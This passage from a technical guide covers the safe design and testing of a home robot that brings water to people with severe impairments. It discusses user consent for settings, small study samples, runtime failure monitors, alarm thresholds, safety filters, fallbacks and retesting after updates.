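| Return to a less gentle setting within the normal range | The user, or whoever can legally decide for them |
| Unlock a tested setting outside the normal range | The same person, after an explanation and a supervised trial |
| Use an untested setting, or one that endangers others | Nobody in the home |

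The maker has to decide which way of changing a setting counts as gentler. Moving the cup farther away keeps the gripper clear of the person's hand but may make them lean out of the chair. Caregivers can also misuse gentle settings by making the robot too slow to be worth using, so the robot should tell the user about every change someone else makes.

If a person can't signal discomfort, the robot must not treat their silence as consent. It should use its most cautious settings, and someone who knows the person's usual reactions should be present until there is good evidence that the robot can work safely alone with the person.

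### Small samples

People with severe impairments are hard to recruit and may tire quickly, so researchers often test on students first. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), nine able-bodied students took part in 540 feedings, and one man with severe motor impairments, Henry Evans, used the robot at home. Keely, Franco and colleagues (2025), in *Kiri-Spoon*, tested a flexible robotic spoon with four disabled adults and ran a separate experiment with 16 people without disabilities. The newer studies follow a similar pattern:

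| Study | Participants with relevant impairments | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, dressing | None reported | 17 |
| Hao and colleagues, dressing | None reported | 12, and 8 for training data |
| Sun and colleagues, dressing | None reported | 9 |
| Jenamani and colleagues, feeding | 21 in the formative study, 2 at home | 1 therapist |
| Padmanabha and colleagues, feeding | 2 | 15, and 14 for training data |
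| Shankar and colleagues, preferences | 10, watching videos | 3 therapists as reviewers |
| Wu and colleagues, feeding and cooking | None reported | 5 per scenario |

Suppose one intended user in 20 has a kind of spasm that the robot handles dangerously. A random sample of two users has a 10% chance of including such a person, and a sample of ten has a 40% chance. The maker needs to sample 59 users for a 95% chance. Healthy volunteers can't replace these users, however many take part. Padmanabha and colleagues strapped healthy volunteers into a wheelchair to restrict their movement, but this can't reproduce a spasm, numb skin or the fatigue of a long illness.

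As with homes, the maker should choose people who differ widely and report each person's results separately. It should test each person on several days, including bad ones. To run more trials without exhausting anyone, the maker could record people's tremors and spasms with a wrist sensor and replay them on a motorised dummy arm. The arm could go through thousands of deliveries, but it would not react to the robot as a person does.

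### A user unlike anyone in the tests

Some customers will still fall outside the range the maker has tested. The installer can check for this by measuring the person's reach, the size and speed of their involuntary movements, and the time they need to signal "stop". Combinations of these traits also matter, because a customer who has spasms and signals slowly is outside the tested range if the maker has tested people with each trait but nobody with both.

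For harmless failures, the maker can combine the person's own results with those of earlier users. If earlier users had an average success rate p and the new person has s successes in n trials, a reasonable estimate of their success rate is:

(Mp + s) / (M + n), where M = (1 − ρ)/ρ

Here ρ is defined as it was for homes, but it measures the correlation between trials with the same user. The formula assumes that success rates among users follow a beta distribution, a standard model for rates that vary between people. With p at 90% and ρ at 0.2, M is 4, so the earlier average counts for only as much as four trials with the new person. If the robot succeeds in six of ten deliveries to that person, the estimate is about 69%. If the person differs from all earlier users in a way that probably affects the task, the earlier average isn't a fair starting point, and the maker should rely only on the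 60% success rate from those ten deliveries.

Ten deliveries provide almost no evidence about rare injuries, so the maker has to set those limits for the worst plausible behaviour. Suppose a person's hand can jerk at 2 metres per second. In the 0.3 seconds the robot needs to react, the hand travels up to 60 centimetres, so it can easily hit a gripper that is placing a cup 20 centimetres away. Slowing the arm doesn't solve this, because even if the arm were still, the hand would exceed 1.40 metres per second, the highest permitted impact speed for a hand against a 5-kilogram robot. The maker has to pad the arm enough to permit the higher speed, or have the robot put the cup on a table beyond the hand's range for a caregiver to move closer.

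The person should then try the robot in stages, first with an empty cup and a caregiver at the stop button, then with water in the cup, and finally without the caregiver. If the robot meets its requirements only while the caregiver is there, the maker should restrict it to attended use in that home.

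## Keeping the margin during use

When a robot works without a caregiver at the stop button, software has to notice a delivery going wrong and intervene. A *runtime monitor* signals when failure or harm looks likely, and a *safety filter* changes or blocks a motion that would break a limit. If neither is enough to save the delivery, the robot needs a *fallback*, such as putting the cup down and asking for help.

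### How a monitor scores each moment

A monitor produces a score several times during a task, and a higher score means that failure looks more likely. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that learns only from successful runs and calculates two scores.

One score measures how unfamiliar the scene is. A network with fixed, random parameters converts the policy's summary of each camera image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce these lists by training on successful runs. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar scenes, so the size of its error serves as the score.

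The other score measures how uncertain the policy is, based on how scattered its motions are when it generates many for the same scene. If the motions form two tight groups, one passing a chair on the left and the other on the right, the policy counts as fairly certain. FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high, so a new rug causes no alarm as long as the policy's motions stay consistent.

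Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents a monitor called Sentinel. A policy usually plans more actions than the robot carries out before the next plan, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel adds up the disagreement between the overlapping parts, and the total grows quickly when the robot behaves erratically.

A robot can also fail without moving erratically, for example by taking the cup to the wrong table. Sentinel therefore also sends video to a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. One such model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough to detect a stalled robot but far too slow to respond to a slipping cup.

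### Setting the alarm threshold

*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from successful runs. The maker records 99 successful deliveries that it did not use to train the monitor, takes the highest score from each and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. If the next successful delivery happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions below, between or above the sorted scores. Five of these positions are above the 95th score, so a threshold there gives a 5% chance of a false alarm.

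With n calibration runs and a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is the following number rounded up:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α)

Ten runs are too few for a 5% target because k would be 11, which is more than the ten runs available. The lowest target ten runs can support is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for small samples and treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

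The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the maker might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%.

Scores change during a task, so many monitors use a threshold that changes too. Some use a band around the average score over time, wide enough that a successful run should stay inside it from start to finish. A simpler method sets a separate threshold for each moment. Separate thresholds catch more failures, but a successful run has many chances to cross one, so the false-alarm guarantee no longer covers the whole run.

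### Why the guarantee weakens in a new home

The calculation assumes that the new delivery is *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. A home with different lamps and cups breaks this assumption. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that such guarantees also don't strictly hold in use because hardware wears, sensors drift and people change how they operate the robot.

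In tests by Römer and colleagues, FIPER flagged an average of 16% of successful runs across false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%, even with the guaranteed band. The tests deliberately included unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee does not cover.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested failure monitors on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects and changed lighting. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For one policy, an existing monitor scored 0.41, while calling every run a failure scored 0.73. Adding runs with altered scenes and reworded requests to the monitor's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54, which was still lower than the score for calling every run a failure.

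The maker of the cup robot should therefore collect its 99 calibration runs from as many homes as possible.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, because the calibration uses only successes. A monitor that produced random scores could meet the 5% false-alarm target while catching only about 5% of failures. To measure how often the monitor catches failures, the maker needs recorded failures, which it can collect from its edge tests. If the monitor catches every one of 59 independent failures, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of failures of that kind.

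### One thousand deliveries

Suppose 5% of deliveries would fail without a monitor, and the monitor detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful deliveries. In 1,000 deliveries:

- 50 would fail, of which the monitor catches 40 and misses 10.
- 950 would succeed, of which the monitor interrupts about 48.

More than half of the alarms are false. At 20 deliveries a day, the robot stops needlessly about once a day. If it gave up at every alarm, the share of completed deliveries would fall from 95% to about 90%.

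As the policy improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. If only 1% of deliveries would fail, then in 1,000 deliveries the same monitor catches 8 failures, misses 2 and interrupts about 50 successful deliveries. The cup robot is allowed a harmless failure in at most 1 in 50 deliveries, and the needless stops alone would exceed that limit. The maker has to lower the false-alarm rate, accept more missed failures, or have the robot first respond to an alarm with a short pause from which it can continue.

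### What recent monitors achieve

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, three in simulation and two on real robots. The table applies their average results to 1,000 deliveries, 50 of which would fail.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Caught, missed and needless stops per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 5% | 40, 10 and 48 |
| FIPER, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 35% | 46, 4 and 333 |
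| FIPER, guaranteed band | 72% | 16% | 36, 14 and 152 |

FIPER should raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in these deliberately unfamiliar conditions, but a household could not tolerate anything close to 333 needless stops in 50 days.

Agia tested Sentinel on a real robot pushing a chair. Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% and the false-alarm rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence for each.

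*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) uses a world model to predict what should follow from the robot's next motions. A second network scores the sequence of predictions for signs of failure. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.94 on fairly short simulated tasks and 0.78 on long household ones. On real robot arms, a failed run scored higher than a successful one 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the policy. Preparing the data for each check took about 0.18 seconds on a data-centre processor, so a household robot with a smaller computer might react more slowly.

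For a robot near a person, the figure that matters most is the *lead time*, the interval between the alarm and the harm. None of these results include it. FIPER's alarms came on average after 30% of the maximum run length, or 47% with the guaranteed band, and Sentinel's came 9.6 seconds after the start. An alarm is useless if the cup has already fallen. Agia says Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

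Earlier alarms can also be less accurate. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of a proposed motion before the robot makes it. On one set of simulated tasks, its alarm came on average 33% of the way through the run, compared with 81% for FIPER, counting each missed failure as 100%. But its balanced accuracy was slightly lower (0.77 against 0.81). *ActProbe* (2026) reports alarms before a failure becomes visible, using only the size of the commands in the policy's current plan and their consistency with its previous plan.

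The cup robot needs about 0.3 seconds to react and 0.87 seconds to stop gently with a full cup. So the maker should mark the moment of spilling or contact in its recorded failures, and count an alarm as useful only if it came at least 1.2 seconds before that moment.

### Filtering the robot's motions

A monitor assesses how the task is going, while a safety filter checks individual commands. The filter runs between the policy and the motors and changes a command only if that command would break a limit. It has to check every command separately because a policy such as π0.5 issues a full second of commands at once, and a person can move during that second.

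A *control barrier function* is a quantity h that is positive inside a limit and zero at the limit. The filter allows h to shrink only at a rate proportional to its present size:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Suppose the arm must stay 10 centimetres from a person. Then h is the distance d minus 0.1 metres, and for a person sitting still the arm's approach speed v must satisfy:

v ≤ γ(d − 0.1)

With γ at 1 per second, the arm may approach at up to 0.40 metres per second from 50 centimetres away, but at only 0.10 from 20 centimetres. If the policy outputs 0.25 at 20 centimetres, the filter reduces it to 0.10. If the person's hand is moving towards the arm at 0.3 metres per second, the arm has to back away at 0.2. The filter needs an accurate distance. If the camera overestimates the 20 centimetres by 10, the filter lets the arm approach at 0.20 metres per second, twice the correct limit.

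*Reachability analysis* identifies in advance the states from which the robot can still avoid a specified harm. With the reaction time and braking of the gentle stop, the arm needs about 37 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres per second and about 13 centimetres from 0.25 metres per second. The filter does not intervene while the arm has more room than its stopping distance, and starts the stop when the room shrinks to that distance. The calculation is easy with only distance and speed, but six quantities with 100 values each give a trillion combinations.

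Spills and toppling are harder to describe with equations, so researchers train networks to predict them. Tsai and colleagues describe a learned filter for toppling and a second filter that interprets the scene. The second filter applied different limits when an arm carried a cup of water and when it carried a dry sponge, and it blocked the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave.

| Filter | Assumptions about the robot | Assumptions about the scene |
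|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | It follows commands as its model predicts and can brake hard enough | Measured distances and speeds are correct to within a known error |
| Reachability analysis | Its longest delay and weakest braking are known | People and obstacles move no faster than a stated speed |
| Learned filter | Its load, grip and wear resemble those in training | The objects and the ways they touch resemble those in training |

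None of these filters protects against a hazard that the designer left out, such as a lamp cord around a pitcher. A filter can also leave the robot stuck, with the policy repeatedly outputting the same motion and the filter blocking it. If this continues for several seconds, the robot should treat it as an alarm.

### Choosing a fallback

The right fallback depends on where the cup is, how close the person is and what the robot can still sense reliably. Every fallback also has some drawback for a person who can't fetch their own water.

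| Fallback | When it suits the cup robot | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold the cup upright | Someone steps into its path, or a camera is blocked | They wait for water, and the robot may block their way |
| Put the cup down | The grip is weakening and a clear surface is in view | The water may be out of reach, and they may lean or stand up to get it |
| Retreat with the cup | A hand is moving close to the arm | The delivery takes longer |
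| Ask the user | The robot can't tell which table they want | They have to understand and answer, perhaps many times a day |
| Call a remote operator | The robot is still stuck after looking again | They wait, and a stranger sees into their home |

The robot should protect the person first, then secure the cup, then try to complete the delivery. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm as the robot passes the chair. The robot stops gently, backs away if there is room, and looks again. If the score has fallen, the robot continues at a lower speed. If not, it puts the cup on a surface it can see clearly and asks what to do.

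The number of new attempts needs a limit. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes policies that repeat a failed action endlessly, and uses separate signals to detect this repetition and jerky motion. For the cup robot, two attempts would be a reasonable limit.

If the alarm came from a blocked camera, the robot can't safely choose a surface, so it should hold the cup still and call for help. It needs a stable arm position because the wait may be long.

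Remote help also needs staff. With the 5% failure rate and the monitor from the first example, about 88 deliveries in 1,000 cause an alarm. A fleet of 10,000 robots making 20 deliveries a day would generate about 17,500 calls a day. At three minutes each, answering them would take about 110 people working eight-hour shifts. The robot therefore has to resolve most alarms itself, and the maker has to plan for times when no operator answers.

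A robot that safely stops before delivering water can still leave someone thirsty. The maker should record how long the person waited for water after each failed delivery, and the robot should alert a caregiver if the wait exceeds an agreed time. A household can also keep a closed bottle with a straw within the person's reach. Without some such backup, the person has a strong reason to override the robot or try to stand up.

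### Wear, moved cameras and changing health

The failure margin can shrink without any single event triggering an alarm. Finger pads wear smooth, a camera slips on its mount, and a person who could reach 28 centimetres in spring may reach only 20 by autumn.

The check at the charging dock can reveal a moved camera or a misaligned arm. To check its grip, the robot can lift a test cup of known weight and friction once a week and record how hard it has to press. If the required force has risen by a fifth since installation, someone should inspect or replace the pads before they reach their limit.

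The robot can also count its failures and give a warning if there are six or more in 100 deliveries. If its normal failure rate is 2%, that many failures would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. At 20 deliveries a day, the check runs every five days and causes about one false warning a year in each home. If the failure rate rises to 10%, the check has a 94% chance of detecting the change within 100 deliveries. If it rises to only 5%, the chance is 38%, so detecting slow wear also requires longer records.

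These counts can miss a decline in the person's health, because the robot may place every cup within its tolerance while the person can no longer reach it. The robot can weigh each cup when it collects it to check whether the person drank. Several untouched cups in a row are a reason for someone to ask what has changed, though the person may just not be thirsty. A caregiver or therapist should repeat the installer's measurements of the person every few months, and again after a fall or hospital stay. Until then, the robot can use gentler settings.

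### Monitors that go out of date

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real robot arms to test how a monitor performs when the robot's task and policy version change. Before the change, the monitor scored a failed run higher than a successful run of the same task 62% of the time. Afterwards this fell to 53.6%, barely better than chance. Moving the alarm threshold can't fix this, because the threshold doesn't affect which runs score higher.

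Their alternative keeps most of the monitor fixed and recalculates its last layer after each run, using only whether the run succeeded. Across all runs after the change, it ranked the pairs correctly 65.6% of the time. It was no better than the fixed monitor in the first ten runs, but in runs 21 to 30 it reached 71%, compared with 51% for the fixed monitor. A cup robot would therefore have about a day of weak monitoring after an update.

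The method also adjusts the threshold, but only after successful runs, because only those can show that an alarm was false. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one successful run in ten has an alarm. In simulation, the false-alarm rate was 8% to 9%, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

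Learning during use has drawbacks. Before any change, the adapting monitor ranked real runs less well than the fixed one (56% against 62%). It also needs each run's outcome to learn, so if every alarm ends the delivery, it can't learn which alarms were needless. The maker could let the robot continue after a random sample of alarms in harmless situations, such as when its gripper is empty and nobody is in the room.

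Jadhav and colleagues chose the strength of most simulated changes to produce failure rates near 40%, so the simulations don't show how the method handles a camera that slips by a millimetre a month. The real runs were recordings, so no monitor could have stopped the arm.

### What to test again after an update

A new policy version can fix one failure and introduce another. The 30,000 clean deliveries made by the old version don't show that the new one is safe. The maker should repeat tests according to what has changed:

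| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New policy | Matched comparison with the old version, edge tests, excluded requests, trials with a dummy foot and hand, and the full series of deliveries |
| New monitor, or a new policy under the old monitor | At least 99 new successful runs to set the threshold, and recorded failures to measure detection and lead time |
| New safety filter or speed limiter | Excessive commands, disconnected sensors and hard stops with a full cup |
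| Replaced camera, gripper or arm part | Calibration and the 20 deliveries of the installation check |
| Change in the user's health | Reach and stopping time, then supervised deliveries |

A monitor needs to be tested again even when only the policy has changed. Zhang and colleagues trained a monitor on runs of one policy, ACT, and used it on another, π0.5. It scored a failed run higher than a successful one only 56% of the time. When they trained on π0.5 and used the monitor on ACT, the figure was 94%.

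The full series of deliveries takes so long that the maker has good reason to combine small changes into a few updates a year. After the tests, the maker can release each update to 100 homes and keep the old version ready to restore. The robots in these homes would make another 30,000 deliveries in 15 days. But a rare dangerous layout could easily be absent from all 100 homes, so the maker should release the update to the remaining homes in stages.

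### Using field records to change the operating range

Each record should include the software version, the light level, the cup's weight, the monitor's scores, any command the filter changed, the fallback used, the outcome and whether a person stepped in. Tsai and colleagues say that testers should report outside intervention as a rescue, not as harm that the robot prevented by itself. The records should also cover near misses. Cameras in a home record private life, so the maker should store measurements instead of video where it can and agree with the household on what it keeps.

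The maker should narrow the operating range quickly and widen it slowly. Suppose the records show nine failures in 150 deliveries between 100 and 120 lux. At the permitted rate of 1 in 50, the maker would expect three failures, and the chance of nine or more would be less than 1%. A maker that checks dozens of conditions will find a few such clusters by luck. Even so, it can raise the lower limit to 120 lux at once, run new trials in dim rooms, and restore the old limit if the problem doesn't appear. A single serious near miss is enough to justify the same response.

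Field records can't justify widening the range in the same way, because a robot that refuses to work below 100 lux produces no results from darker rooms. The refusals do show what to test next. If many people ask for water at night, the maker might try lowering the limit to 80 lux. It would run the trials at 70 lux, to allow for errors in the installer's light meter, and would need 150 deliveries without a failure, as for the original limit. It would also have to repeat the spill and contact tests in that light, then try the new limit in a few homes with someone present.

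The records also leave out requests that people no longer make. If the robot has left three cups of water on the kitchen counter instead of bringing them, the person may stop asking for water in the evening, and the robot's success rate will rise. The maker should also track the number of requests and call the household when it drops.
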